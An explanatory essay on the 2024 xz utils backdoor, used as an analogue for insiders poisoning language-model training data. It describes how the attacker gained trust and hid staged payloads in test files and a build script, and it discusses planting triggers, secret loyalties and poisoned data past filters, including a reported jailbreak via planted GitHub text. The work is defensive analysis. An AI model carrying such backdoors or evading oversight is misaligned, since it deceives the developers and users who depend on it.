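# The 2024 xz utils backdoor as an analogue for insider poisoning of AI training data

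## How software releases and training corpora are made

XZ Utils is a free set of data-compression tools for Linux and other Unix-like systems. Its core is liblzma, a library of code that other programs load and use. Lasse Collin started the project and maintained it for years, mostly alone. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found that a newer member of the project, who went by the name Jia Tan, had hidden a backdoor in two releases. A backdoor is deliberately hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. This one would have let its owner into servers running OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. The case is one of the best-known examples of a software supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts a product while others are still assembling it and the victims then install it themselves.

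Developers of large language models also build their products from material by many people. A model learns from a corpus, the text its developer trains it on, and someone who adds or alters documents there can change how the model behaves. An employee or contractor might therefore do to a corpus what Jia Tan did to xz. How similar the two acts would be depends on how people make each product, especially who can change what at each step.

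### From a public repository to a user's machine

An open-source C library begins as source code in a public repository, today often on GitHub, where anyone can read the files and their history and propose changes. Only a maintainer, a person with the right to change the project and publish its releases, can accept a proposed change. In a large project, several maintainers check each other's work. The xz project had "a single intermittently burned out maintainer", according to lecture slides from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL (2026), so once Jia Tan had the same rights as Collin, hardly anyone was left to check the changes.

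Besides C code, a repository holds build scripts, which turn source files into a working program, and test files, which are sample inputs for checking that the program handles them correctly. In the conference talk *Attacks from Wonderland*, Stephen Magill (2024) points out that a compression library has to keep both intact and broken compressed files for its tests. Files full of unreadable bytes therefore don't look out of place in such a project.

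Distributors often build the library from a release tarball, an archive of source files that the maintainer publishes, rather than from the repository. The two can differ for good reasons. Projects that use the GNU build tools, as xz does, generate a long configuration script from shorter templates and ship the generated script so that people who build the library need not install those tools. But a person who reads only the repository does not see everything that will run, and a single maintainer, working on a private computer, decides what goes into the archive. Jia Tan exploited this difference between tarball and repository. By Magill's account, the build script that unpacked the hidden code was in the files that distributors received but not in the repository. Maintainers normally sign the tarball cryptographically, but a signature proves only who published it.

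A Linux distribution such as Debian or Fedora then turns thousands of separate projects into installable packages. A packager downloads the tarball, adds the distribution's own patches and build instructions, and submits the result for compiling. The packager can change anything in the package. An upstream maintainer, who works on the original project, has no such right but can still run code during the build, because compiling the package runs the project's build script. Scrutiny at this stage varies considerably. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, suggested when the news broke that the backdoor may have got into Debian partly because Debian had no dedicated xz maintainer, only occasional updates by people who normally worked on other things.

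Distributions also link programs whose developers never linked them. OpenSSH as released by its developers does not use liblzma, but several distributions patch it to work with systemd, the software that starts and supervises services on most Linux machines. The patch adds a systemd library that depends on liblzma. Magill remarks that nobody would learn of this dependency by reading OpenSSH's source code. Each decision was reasonable on its own, but together they put a compression library inside the login service, with all of that service's privileges.

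On the user's machine, a package manager checks the distribution's signature, installs the package and later updates it. Users could inspect or replace any of this but almost never do. The main remaining protection is delay, since most distributions keep new versions in a testing branch before moving them to the stable one. The two backdoored versions came out on 24 February and 9 March 2024, according to the timeline in *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), and Debian reverted to an older version on 28 March. By then, the code had reached some testing distributions and openSUSE Tumbleweed, which ships new versions continuously, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz, a small project, by the count in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

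### From web pages to a trained model

The chain of steps that produces a language model is longer, and developers publish much less of it. It starts with collecting data. *The H-Elena Trojan Virus to Infect Model Weights* (Tejedor, Zuheros and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual sources: books, Wikipedia articles, scraped web pages, research papers, open-source code, news and forum conversations. Nearly everyone can change the material at this step, by putting up a web page or editing an encyclopedia article. The developer's engineers decide which sources to crawl, buy or license.

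Next, programs filter the text by stripping out page formatting and discarding documents that look like spam or noise, sometimes by fixed rules and sometimes with a small model that scores each document. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2024) warns that attackers can easily get past such cleaning by designing their text around its constraints. An outsider has to guess at those constraints, but the engineers who maintain the filters can read and weaken them. In *AI Integrity*, a report on defending models against tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) therefore want developers to protect the filters as well as the data. They recommend that more than one person approve any change to a filter, and that developers periodically plant known-bad samples to check that the filter still catches them.

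Much of the text on the web is copied, so another program looks for duplicates and near-duplicates and keeps one of each. An outsider who plants a thousand copies of one page may be left with a single document in the corpus, but deduplication does little against somebody who can add files to storage after the program has run. Just as a release tarball can differ from its repository, the text used for training can differ from the text that passed the filters if somebody with write access changes the files in between. Banerjee and Aarne propose storage that nobody can overwrite, a log of every transformation, and periodic hashing, which computes a short fingerprint of each file and compares it with an earlier one.

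Engineers then mix the sources in chosen proportions, such as the ratio of web text to code, and may repeat some of them. Mixing can weaken an attack that nobody has noticed. Tejedor and colleagues think that clean datasets that answer the same questions as a poisoned one would compete with it during training and might offset its influence. Whoever sets the proportions can affect that competition. The record of these choices is often poor. Google Cloud describes AI training as frequently a series of ad hoc steps that no central configuration records, and says the tools for storing and changing datasets are less mature than those for code. A public code repository at least records a name with every change, though the name may be false.

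The mixture goes into pretraining, the first and largest training stage. A program reads the text in batches and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, to improve the predictions slightly. No person decides what the model learns from a given document. Staff can change the settings, replace the data or stop the run, and they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way.

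After pretraining, many developers do mid-training, which continues on smaller sets of selected or synthetic data before they teach the model to act as an assistant. A fairly small group of people picks this data. If an existing model generates the synthetic data, anyone who has tampered with that model can use it to influence the new one. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass its hidden dispositions to its successors in this way, and they advise developers to record which model produced each sample. A record of where a document or file came from and who changed it is called its provenance.

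In post-training, the developer shapes the assistant with example conversations and ratings of answers. Most of this data comes from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne conclude that an attacker generally needs inside access to poison it. They also think developers probably vet it less strictly than web text, because developers expect attackers on the web and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. However, users can influence the data if the developer trains on their "thumbs up" ratings, and outside firms that supply examples also hold a position of trust.

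Users download the finished weights or, more often, access them through a service running on the developer's machines. An attacker could replace the weights at this last step, but a developer who compares the fingerprint of the weights in service with that of the approved checkpoint would notice. This check doesn't work during training because the weights change at every update, so there is no fixed version to compare them with.

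### Backdoors, triggers and insiders

A poisoned document is a training document that somebody inserted or altered to change how the trained model behaves. The change need not be a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might favour one government's views all the time. Banerjee and Aarne consider this bias relatively easy to find, because evaluators can reveal the pattern by repeatedly asking the model about politics.

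A backdoored model is harder to catch because it behaves normally and passes its tests until it meets a trigger, the input that makes it show the hidden behaviour. The trigger might be an ordinary phrase, a random string of letters, or a feature of the setting, such as signs that the model is working on a government's code. The payload is the part of the attack that does the harm. In a coding model, it might be a subtle security flaw in the program the user asked for. A more ambitious attacker would try to give the model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. The attacker would set no trigger, and the model would choose when to act on the loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of early 2026 could not yet scheme for somebody in this way, but that models might be able to in the near future.

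An insider is someone whose legitimate access lets them change the product without breaking in. At an AI developer, insiders include the engineer who maintains a filter and the chief executive, whom Banerjee and Aarne treat as a special concern because senior leaders can often override security controls. Someone who plants text on the public web is an outsider, even if that text ends up in the same corpus as an insider's. Banerjee and Aarne call the outsider's method "spray and pray" because the attacker controls neither whether the text survives filtering nor what the model learns from it. The method can still work. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public GitHub repositories and so opened a way around the safety guardrails of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. An insider can read the filters beforehand and may be able to learn afterwards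 whether their documents got through.

Outsiders can gain inside access by recruiting an insider or becoming one. A foreign intelligence service may recruit an employee. Jia Tan joined the xz project as an ordinary volunteer and, by Magill's account, became a maintainer about a year later.

### Who compared them, and what the comparison claims

Engineers were already treating training as a kind of software build before the backdoor was discovered. In October 2023, Google (2023) proposed extending SLSA, a specification for signed records of how software was built, to machine-learning models, partly so that users could spot a model trained on bad data. In slides for a January 2024 webinar at the US standards agency NIST, Mihai Maruseac matched "build" with "training" and "artifact" with "model", but noted that data, code, configuration and models are intertwined in AI.

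A talk by Magill, a vice president at the software supply-chain company Sonatype, appears to be the earliest to compare xz itself to the poisoning of training data. He gave it in Las Vegas about five months after Freund's discovery. Magill drew on Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, which described a compiler (a program that turns source code into executable form) that would secretly add a backdoor to the login program and to every new copy of itself. Magill suggested that an attacker could do the same during training and hide the result in the model's weights, which he called "just as inscrutable as binary executables". He told the story of Jia Tan's slow rise at some length but did not apply it to an AI developer's staff.

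In April 2025, Tejedor and colleagues used xz to argue that a person could alter an established dataset, library or model by earning the trust of the team that maintains it, and they listed this separately from publishing text and waiting for scrapers to collect it. They make the point briefly, in a paper about something else. Other writers connect xz with AI differently. Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem*, for example, is about AI making attacks on open-source projects more common, not about training data.

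Applied to an insider who poisons a corpus, the comparison comes to three claims.

1. The attacker holds a trusted position.
2. The harmful material sits in content that nobody reads.
3. An automated process turns that content into the product.

The xz attack indisputably depended on a trusted position. O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* contrasts it with most supply-chain attacks, in which someone slips malware past an honest maintainer; the xz attackers managed to install a corrupt one. Whether poisoning a training corpus also depends on a trusted position is an open question, because outsiders can add text to a corpus too. If planted web pages work about as well as an insider's documents, then monitoring staff, the obvious lesson of xz, guards only one route into the corpus.

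People learn nothing from looking at a compressed test file, but they can usually read a training document. Tejedor and colleagues rate a poisoned dataset as a weaker method than poisoned weights partly because people can inspect text more easily than weights. A poisoned document is hard to find mostly because there is so much text around it, though some attacks also disguise the text itself. Developers can search readable text for poisoned documents by machine, even when there is too much for people to read.

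The two products differ most visibly in their automated process. A build script does what its author wrote, and Jia Tan could run the build on a private machine to check whether the backdoor worked before publishing anything. Training is statistical, and the effect of poisoned data depends on everything else in the training mixture. An attacker can rehearse on a small model, but a full rehearsal of a large pretraining run would cost about as much as the run itself.

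## How Jia Tan became a trusted maintainer of xz

On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a patch, a proposed change to the code, to the xz developers' mailing list. It added a small file of settings for text editors. A month later Jia Tan sent a second patch, which fixed an apparent build problem, and more patches followed. Software engineer Russ Cox, who compiled *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) within days of Freund's warning, thought these early patches looked fine even in retrospect.

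Ruby Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, dates Jia Tan's GitHub account, JiaT75, to January 2021 and notes that its owner immediately began contributing to projects other than xz. One was libarchive, another library for compressed files. In November 2021 Jia Tan replaced a safe text-printing function in libarchive with a less safe one, and the maintainers accepted the change without noticing anything odd. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, could not determine whether that change was related to xz.

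### The pressure on Lasse Collin

Collin merged the first commit (a recorded change) under Jia Tan's email address on 7 February 2022. By late April he had accepted four of Jia Tan's patches. Jia Tan sent another on 19 April, and three days later someone signing as Jigar Kumar complained that it had not been merged, writing that "patches spend years on this mailing list."

On 19 May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of xz was still maintained. Collin apologised for his slowness and said Jia Tan had been helping him off-list and might get a bigger role, because his own resources were too limited and something had to change.

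Kumar then became ruder. On 7 June he wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer and that Collin had lost interest. Collin replied the next day that he hadn't lost interest, but that his ability to care had been "fairly limited mostly due to longterm mental health issues", and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. A week later, Kumar accused him of choking his own repository. On 21 June Ens said he was sorry about Collin's health, told him "the community desires more", and suggested he give up maintaining either the C version or the Java one. The next day Kumar publicly asked Jia Tan why they couldn't simply commit the waiting patch. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

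Kumar and Ens sent at least seven messages in two months. Cox concludes that the campaign worked, and it may well have. But Collin had already raised the idea of a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, after one complaint from Kumar and one fairly polite question from Ens. He and Jia Tan were also talking off-list, so the public archive contains only part of what persuaded him. Kumar and Ens's emails may mostly have made it harder for Collin to slow down a change he was already considering.

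### From helper to maintainer

After that, Jia Tan's access grew in small steps. Most of the dates in the table come from Cox. The Fedora date comes from Björn Persson, who wrote to a Fedora mailing list after the discovery.

| Date | What changed | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2022 | Jia Tan joined the project's organisation on GitHub | Disputed |
| 30 November 2022 | Bug reports began going to an address that reached both Collin and Jia Tan | Collin |
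| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan merged changes directly, which proves commit rights | Presumably Collin, who must have granted the rights |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan built a release, 5.4.2 | Jia Tan |
| 20 March 2023 | Google's OSS-Fuzz, which tests programs with malformed input, began sending its bug reports to Jia Tan | Jia Tan asked, Collin approved |
| 4 May 2023 | Fedora's xz package included Jia Tan's public signing key | Fedora's packagers |
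| 19 January 2024 | The xz website moved to GitHub, where Jia Tan controlled it | Jia Tan, presumably with Collin's help |
| 20 March 2024 | Collin proposed Jia Tan as co-maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel | Collin |

*Wolves in the Repository*, by Piotr Przymus and Thomas Durieux, draws on GitHub's event logs among other records and differs from Cox's account on two steps. It has Jia Tan creating the GitHub organisation on 12 December 2022, and so owning it from the start, and making a first release the next day. In Cox's account, Jia Tan joined the organisation in October, and Collin was still building releases in January 2023. Collin's statement on the project's own site, Tukaani, doesn't settle who created the organisation. He writes there that only he ever had access to the main website and the project's own code server. Jia Tan had access to what GitHub hosted, including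 one subdomain.

By mid-2023 Jia Tan, or someone else, was also preparing for the backdoor. In June a contributor called Hans Jansen sent two patches that let the library choose between versions of a function at startup, a mechanism the backdoor later needed. Collin reworked the change and Jia Tan merged the final version. In July Jia Tan got OSS-Fuzz to turn the mechanism off in its tests, saying that it conflicted with a testing tool. According to Lins and colleagues, the conflict was real.

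Jia Tan added the files that held the hidden code on 23 February 2024 and published version 5.6.0 the next day. Jia Tan began lobbying Linux distributions at once, and by 27 February was emailing Richard Jones about an update for Fedora. On 25 March Hans Jansen reappeared to ask Debian for version 5.6.1, and several unknown names supported his request. On 28 March, the day Freund privately warned Debian, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to take the new version too.

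On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop linking to liblzma, which would apparently have cut the backdoor off from OpenSSH. Systemd's developers merged the change on 5 March. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the attacker knew the change was coming and moved faster because of it.

### The useful work

Very little of Jia Tan's work on xz was harmful. After the discovery, Collin had to review almost three years of commits and confirmed eight as malicious. Nealon notes that most of Jia Tan's seemingly legitimate work is still in the source code.

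Przymus and Durieux found that Jia Tan reviewed fairly complicated code reasonably well. By 2023 Jia Tan was also handling announcements, releases and users' questions, and was more active with users than Collin. But most of the lines Jia Tan changed were in documentation and translations. Przymus and Durieux suspect machine translation because of the number of languages, and they found signs that Jia Tan used a grammar checker and searched compiler-tool warnings for things to fix. Such jobs produce a steady stream of contributions that reviewers don't examine closely. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make it even easier to build a record like this.

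Jia Tan's useful work was the main reason the attack got as far as it did. It gave Collin a real reason to trust Jia Tan. In the months after Jia Tan's first accepted commit, the project recorded 65 commits thanking a contributor, against a median of 16 a year before, so to Collin a stagnant project seemed to be reviving. The work also made spot checks unlikely to expose Jia Tan, since a few commits picked at random would almost certainly have been honest. Przymus and Durieux doubt that anyone could have reliably distinguished Jia Tan's pattern of work from that of a keen and capable volunteer. An engineer who meant to poison a training corpus would presumably look similar, doing years of real filtering and cleaning work and adding only a few bad files.

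### What is documented and what is inferred

The emails, commits, signatures and dates are on record, and Collin has confirmed that Jia Tan created and signed the backdoored tarballs. Any claim about who was behind the name is an inference.

The simpler explanation is that Jia Tan was a long-prepared impostor rather than an honest developer whose account was stolen, though the evidence doesn't rule out theft. Freund raised the possibility of theft in his first public warning but thought it unlikely, because Jia Tan had been publicly discussing supposed fixes for errors that the backdoor caused. Persson pointed out that the same key had apparently signed both the new tarballs and older ones, so a thief would have needed the key, the GitHub account and probably every other credential.

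Most writers treat Kumar and Ens as sock puppets, meaning false identities that the attacker ran. Cox calls this likely, citing the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses never appeared elsewhere online, even in leaked databases, and never returned to the xz list. Addresses that real people have used for years usually turn up somewhere. Przymus and Durieux counted eight new users on the mailing list during the period of pressure, six of whom were active only then. But they found no direct link between any of the accounts, and they leave open whether Hans Jansen's patches were genuine improvements. One group probably ran all these accounts, but the evidence is their timing and shared purpose, and nobody has technical proof.

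The evidence that a state was responsible is weaker. Dave Aitel, an American security researcher, thought the operation fit the pattern of APT29, a hacking group widely believed to work for Russian foreign intelligence. He cited general traits, such as patience and careful concealment. Molly, a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept (2024) that she saw no sign yet of whether a state, a hacking group or a rogue developer was responsible.

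Some programmers tried to work out Jia Tan's location from the times of the commits. Alejandro Colomar's *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (2024) began a public thread about this on the Openwall mailing list on 10 April. Jacob Bachmeyer replied that the theory of an office in the time zone three hours ahead of UTC seemed to be backwards, because the busiest hours began at nine in the morning in the zone three hours *behind* UTC. That zone and its neighbours cover some Atlantic islands and a few eastern parts of South America, which Bachmeyer thought unlikely bases for such an operation. Within two days Colomar said he had found a mistake in his own analysis. Jia Tan could also have chosen the recorded times, because Git, the system that stores the code's history, records whatever time the user's computer reports. In another message Bachmeyer called it "a big 'if'" whether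 anyone would find enough evidence for a firm attribution.

Adrian Mastronardi (2026) writes in *Half a Second*, a book-length account last updated in July 2026, that the operator of the Jia Tan account has never been identified and may never be. Lasse Collin, the original maintainer of xz, has promised an article on how the backdoor got into the releases but has not finished it.

### Could the contribution records have exposed the persona?

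In a study published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, on 13 May 2025, Nealon tested whether public records alone could pick out someone like Jia Tan. Nealon collected the full GitHub and Git history of xz and a control group of 19 other packages that systemd depends on directly or indirectly. The control projects had between 14 and 307 contributors. Nealon loaded the data into a graph database, which stores people, commits and projects as points joined by links, and queried it for two of Jia Tan's habits that commentators had found odd.

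One query looked for people who had written an unusually large share of a project's commits for the time they had been around. The other looked for newcomers who merged their own pull requests (GitHub's form for proposing a change) without review by anybody else. This second query matched 40 people, about 2% of the 1,996 who had ever opened a pull request in these projects. Nealon then narrowed the list:

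- Dropping everyone who had contributed for two years or more before first merging their own work left 19.
- Dropping those whose first commit was more than four years old left 7.
- Dropping records in which the first self-merge did not come after the first commit left 4.

Jia Tan was one of the four contributors and had 24 unreviewed merges, the first ten months after Jia Tan's first commit. Nealon judged the other three harmless. Contributor A had become the main maintainer of a project after meeting the previous maintainer in person, and Nealon confirmed on the website of a large American technology company that A worked there. Contributor B had worked on the same project for years before it moved to GitHub. Contributor C had an email address at the company where the project's maintainer worked.

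Nealon concludes that the query is suitable for finding possible cases of social engineering, and a list of four from nearly 2,000 people is short enough to check by hand. But the test was easy, because Nealon knew whom the query had to find and chose the cut-offs after looking at the results. The data contain only one known impostor, so we can't tell how many others the same cut-offs would miss. Contributor A, who was also on the list, was a more extreme case than Jia Tan, first self-merging after two months and doing so 43 times.

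The way Nealon cleared the other three is more informative, I think, than the query itself.

The evidence that cleared them came from a meeting, an employer and an older history under another address, not from the pattern of merges. Jia Tan had no comparable evidence. Jia Tan first self-merged in December 2022, so somebody running the query then could have asked about it 14 months before the backdoor. They would have asked Collin, and he would have vouched for his new co-maintainer.

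### What each person could have checked

The others relied on Collin's decision. In June 2022 he could have searched for Kumar and Ens and found no trace of them outside his own mailing list. He could also have asked Jia Tan for a video call, an employer's name or a colleague who had met Jia Tan in person. Debian's package maintainers already do something similar when they meet a newcomer and look at proof of identity before signing the newcomer's cryptographic key. Lins and colleagues suggest that projects could require digital proof of identity under the EU's eIDAS rules whenever they promote someone to maintainer, but concede that an attacker might steal an identity, or bribe or blackmail its owner.

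Few open-source projects asked for any of this in 2022, and many of their developers never meet. An AI company, however, knows who its employees are and can sue them. Lins and colleagues consider this rather weak protection, because an attacker employed by the company will act in ways they can plausibly deny.

Collin could also have set GitHub to require a second person's approval for every change. But the project had only two maintainers, and Collin was exhausted, so this would have added to the work he was trying to reduce. It also would not have covered the release tarballs, which Jia Tan built and uploaded separately.

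OSS-Fuzz checked Jia Tan's requests. When Jia Tan asked to become the main contact, Collin approved the request and confirmed that Jia Tan was an official co-maintainer. For the later request to switch off part of the testing, a bot verified that Jia Tan had contributed to xz and was one of its listed contacts, and someone quickly approved the change. Jonathan Metzman, a Google security engineer, explained afterwards that developers decide which parts of a project OSS-Fuzz tests. Its staff could have asked Collin whether he knew about the request, though he had worked on the feature involved and might have seen nothing wrong with it.

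Fedora's packagers could also have asked Collin whether Jia Tan's signing key was genuine, and he would have said yes. They would have learned more by asking why the tarball contained a script that the repository did not, although harmless differences of that kind were common. Debian's developers could have made a simpler check on 25 March 2024, when Hans Jansen was urging them to adopt a new version of a core library. An online search would have found no trace of him except his patches to xz.

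## How the backdoor was hidden in test files and a build script

By early 2024 Jia Tan could both change the xz repository and publish its releases, and the backdoor needed both. Its payload was an object file, which is compiled code that a build combines with other pieces to make the finished library. Committing such a file openly would have looked suspicious, as Russ Cox notes in *The xz attack shell script* (2024). So Jia Tan compressed and encrypted it, hid it in a test file in the public repository, and put the commands that started the unpacking in a build script that only the release tarballs contained.

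### The files in the repository

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added test files in a commit titled "Tests: Add a few test files" (Fernhout, 2024). The backdoor used two of them, bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz and good-large_compressed.lzma.

Like other compression libraries, xz keeps both intact and broken sample files for testing. Files whose names start with "good-" must decompress without error, and those starting with "bad-" must fail to decompress. Developers made many of the samples in a hex editor, a program for editing raw bytes, so "there is no better 'source code' than the files themselves", according to the directory's README, which survives in Debian's *xz, .lzma, and .lz Test Files*. That sentence was there long before Jia Tan arrived. In most projects, a reviewer can ask what source an unreadable file came from, but reviewers of this directory already had an explanation for why there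 might not be one.

Both files also matched their names. The "bad" file held three compressed streams, a corrupt one between two valid ones, as Jia Tan accurately stated in the README. Jia Tan had corrupted the middle stream by swapping a few byte values, which a script could swap back. The "good" file did decompress. Gynvael Coldwind's *xz/liblzma: Bash-stage Obfuscation Explained* (2024) shows that its output alternated between a kilobyte of the letter A and two kilobytes of hidden code that looked like noise. A reader who commented on the post wondered if the pattern was meant to pass for a test of whether xz can tell compressible data from incompressible data.

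The project's general test would have covered both of the files that hid the backdoor. In his commit-by-commit review on Tukaani, the project's site, Collin explains that the test script picks its samples by name, so adding a file is enough to get it decompressed. An earlier version of Collin's script does this. Both files should have passed, because the one named "bad" was corrupt and the other was valid. In his public warning, which Delalande (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, quoted in full, Freund wrote that 5.6.0 didn't even use these files for any tests. Nobody had written a test specifically for them, but this was weaker evidence than it sounds, since the script handled legitimate samples the same way. In March Jia Tan added a special test for the "bad" file anyway, and Collin counts that commit as part of the backdoor.

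According to Tukaani, the test files are harmless without the trigger code, which was never in the Git repository. After the discovery, the developers discussed rewriting the project's history to remove the files, mainly to stop antivirus warnings, but decided against it.

### The script in the tarballs

The xz tarballs include a generated script called configure, which inspects the machine and writes a Makefile, a list of steps that the program make follows to compile and link the library. By convention, configure and some of the templates it is generated from, written in a language called m4, appear only in the tarballs. One of these templates, build-to-host.m4, translates directory names from one format to another and comes from Gnulib, a collection of source code that GNU projects share. Jia Tan put an altered copy of this template into the tarballs of versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

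In the same mailing-list thread as Delalande, Collin Funk (2024) compared the copy with Gnulib's original and found fairly few changes. Jia Tan had raised the file's serial number, which marks its version, from 3 to 30 and added some lines that were hard to read but looked much like the lines around them. The comment above the most important line described a routine search for standard settings, but the line searched for the "bad" test file. The code after it set a variable that neither Funk nor another contributor to the Openwall thread could find in use anywhere else. Another variable had "prefix" in its name but held a file name ending, "xz", which is also the name of the decompression program.

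Cox thinks the changes would look fairly plausible to anyone who thought to check. He lists the newer copyright year among them, but the original that Funk used already had that year, so it may have come from Gnulib.

Jia Tan also added build-to-host.m4 to the list of files that Git should leave out of the repository. Lins and colleagues call this essential preparation for the attack. In his review, however, Collin calls the entry correct, because the build tools add the file automatically along with several other templates. An honest maintainer could have made the same commit, so a reviewer could not have recognized the attack by reading it.

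For version 5.6.0, GitHub offered archives it had generated automatically from the repository and four that Jia Tan had uploaded by hand, with signature files. Freund found the altered build script only in the uploaded archives. Packagers who chose a signed archive, usually the more careful choice, therefore got the backdoor, while the automatic archives contained the two test files without the script that would extract the backdoor from them.

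The script was also harmless by itself. It contained neither a payload nor the name of either test file. It searched the source files for a short marker and did nothing if it found none. FreeBSD, a Unix-like system separate from Linux, received neither the test files nor the script. When Xin Li (2024) removed version 5.6.0 from FreeBSD, Li noted that the attack was not the direct reason, because FreeBSD's import process had left out the test cases and build scripts.

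A normal build doesn't run test files as code, so Jia Tan had to add a step that did. Someone who poisons a training corpus doesn't need such a step, because the model already learns from every document it is trained on.

### From configure to the finished library

Three pieces were hidden in the test files. The *unpacker* was a short shell script inside the "bad" file. The *installer*, a much longer shell script, and the *payload* were both inside the "good" file. They worked as follows when a packager built the library.

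1. The packager runs configure. Its extra commands come from the altered template, and Fernhout notes that the tarball already contained a configure script generated from it. Those commands find the "bad" file by its marker, swap the byte values back and decompress the result, which is the unpacker.
2. The unpacker decompresses the "good" file, throws away the As and joins up the noise, about 33 kilobytes in all. It decodes a small part at the end, which is the installer.
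3. The installer checks the machine and the build. If everything suits it, it edits the Makefile. The new lines have names like those of their neighbours and are scattered through the file, so someone who opened it would not see them together.
4. The packager runs make. When make reaches liblzma, one of the new lines starts the whole sequence again, from the "bad" file onwards. This time the installer detects that the build is further along and goes on to the payload.
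5. The installer decrypts the rest of the noise with a stronger cipher and gets the payload, an object file of about 88,000 bytes. The name of this file differs from that of a genuine xz object file by one character, a hyphen in place of an underscore.
6. The installer takes a genuine xz source file, which computes checksums, and recompiles it with an added call to the payload. It edits the text on its way to the compiler, so the source file on disk doesn't change. The new object file, with the payload inside, replaces the genuine one, and make links it into liblzma.

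Fernhout asked on the mailing list whether the script ran twice, because its many checks made the order hard to follow. Cox's walkthrough confirms that it did.

The installer also discarded most error messages, and if compiling or linking failed, it restored the original object files so that the packager would get a working, clean library. In a detail Cox calls "very tidy", it had the compiler record the genuine file's name in the debugging information.

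All this depended on the exact text of xz's source, which other people could change. On 11 January 2024 Collin renamed one of the files that the installer checked. Cox assumes that the attackers had been at work well before then and had to adapt their script to the change. According to Collin's review, Jia Tan at first disliked his restructuring of this part of the code but changed their mind in January. The record doesn't show whether the backdoor was the reason.

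### Inside the SSH server

Several distributions had connected their SSH server to liblzma through systemd's library, so the payload loaded whenever the server started. It then had to take control of a function in the cryptography library.

The checksum code that the installer had edited chooses between versions of itself at startup, a feature that Hans Jansen's patches had introduced. The library makes this choice while the system's loader is still filling in a table of addresses for the library functions the program uses. The loader then makes the table read-only to defend against attackers who corrupt memory. This defence requires the loader to fill the table early, because it can only lock a finished table. The payload used the short interval before the lock, and the installer switched on early loading where a distribution had not asked for it.

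Freund, who stressed that he wasn't a security researcher, traced what happened next. The payload attached itself to the loader and waited until the loader looked up RSA_public_decrypt, which the SSH server calls to check RSA signatures. It then put the address of its own function in the table in place of the real one and detached itself. To locate functions, it also had to read through the libraries' lists of function names in memory, and this slow step led Freund to investigate.

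From then on, the server ran the attacker's function whenever a user tried to log in with an RSA key. An ordinary user would have noticed only a delay. Freund saw that the function called back into the genuine cryptography library, presumably to carry out the normal check.

According to Lins and colleagues, when the attacker tried to log in, the function took a command from the certificate that the attacker's computer presented and had the system run it as root, the administrator account with full privileges. The attacker didn't need a password or an account on the machine, and never had to finish logging in.

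The function did this only for someone who held a particular private key. The owner of a private key uses it to sign data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The backdoor needed only the public key, so neither a researcher with a complete copy of the payload nor a criminal who read about it after 29 March could have used it against a server. If the backdoor had reached the stable distributions, the key's holder would have had access to a very large number of servers and could have kept that access to themselves.

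The key also hid the backdoor from testing, because the trigger was a certificate that only one party could make. A tool that sends a server large numbers of malformed logins has a reasonable chance of setting off an ordinary bug, but almost no chance of producing a valid signature by accident.

### When the backdoor stayed inactive

The backdoor could act on a certificate only if the installer's checks had passed during the build and the payload's checks had passed at start-up. Some checks only avoided machines where the code could not have worked and where a failed build would have brought complaints. Others seem intended to keep the code away from people who might investigate. The build checks in the table come from Cox and the start-up checks from Freund. In the last column, the first row is Freund's own reading, and the rest is mostly inferred from what each check does.

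| Stage | The backdoor stayed inactive if | Who was therefore less likely to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Nobody was building a Debian or RPM package | Investigators trying to reproduce the problem by compiling xz themselves |
| Build | The machine was not 64-bit Intel or AMD hardware running Linux | Packagers for other systems, whose builds might have broken |
| Build | The build used a compiler other than GCC, or a linker other than GNU's | Developers with other tools, for the same reason |
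| Build | The choice of function at startup was switched off, or its source code looked different | Packagers who had disabled or patched that feature |
| Build | The Makefile lacked the lines that the installer meant to edit around | Packagers with unusual builds, who might have seen an edit go wrong |
| Start-up | The program was not /usr/sbin/sshd, the SSH server | Users and testers of xz and of other programs that load liblzma |
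| Start-up | The TERM setting was present, as it is when a person works in a terminal window | Administrators and developers starting the server by hand |
| Start-up | Settings for debugging or profiling the loader were present | People tracing how the loader finds functions |
| Start-up | The payload detected a debugger, at least in some situations | People stepping through the server's code |
| Start-up | The LANG setting, which selects a language, was missing | Unclear |

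RPM is the package format of Fedora and Red Hat, so Debian and RPM packages together cover many of the most widely used Linux distributions. The check for a package build probably did the most to protect the attack. A developer who suspected liblzma would naturally download the tarball, compile it and inspect the result, and that copy would have been clean. The payload's own checks gave similar protection. When Freund first started the server outside systemd, the slowdown disappeared, and he had to clear nearly all the environment settings before it came back. He also thought other servers linked to systemd's library might be affected, since he had not traced every check.

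Some of the checks were badly written. Version 5.6.1 added a check that the machine was running Linux and repeated it five times in a row. Coldwind wondered if somebody was making up for having forgotten it earlier. The installer had its own copy of the check, but it did nothing because a couple of spaces were missing. Cox credits Jakub Wilk with spotting that error.

### The replacement files of March 2024

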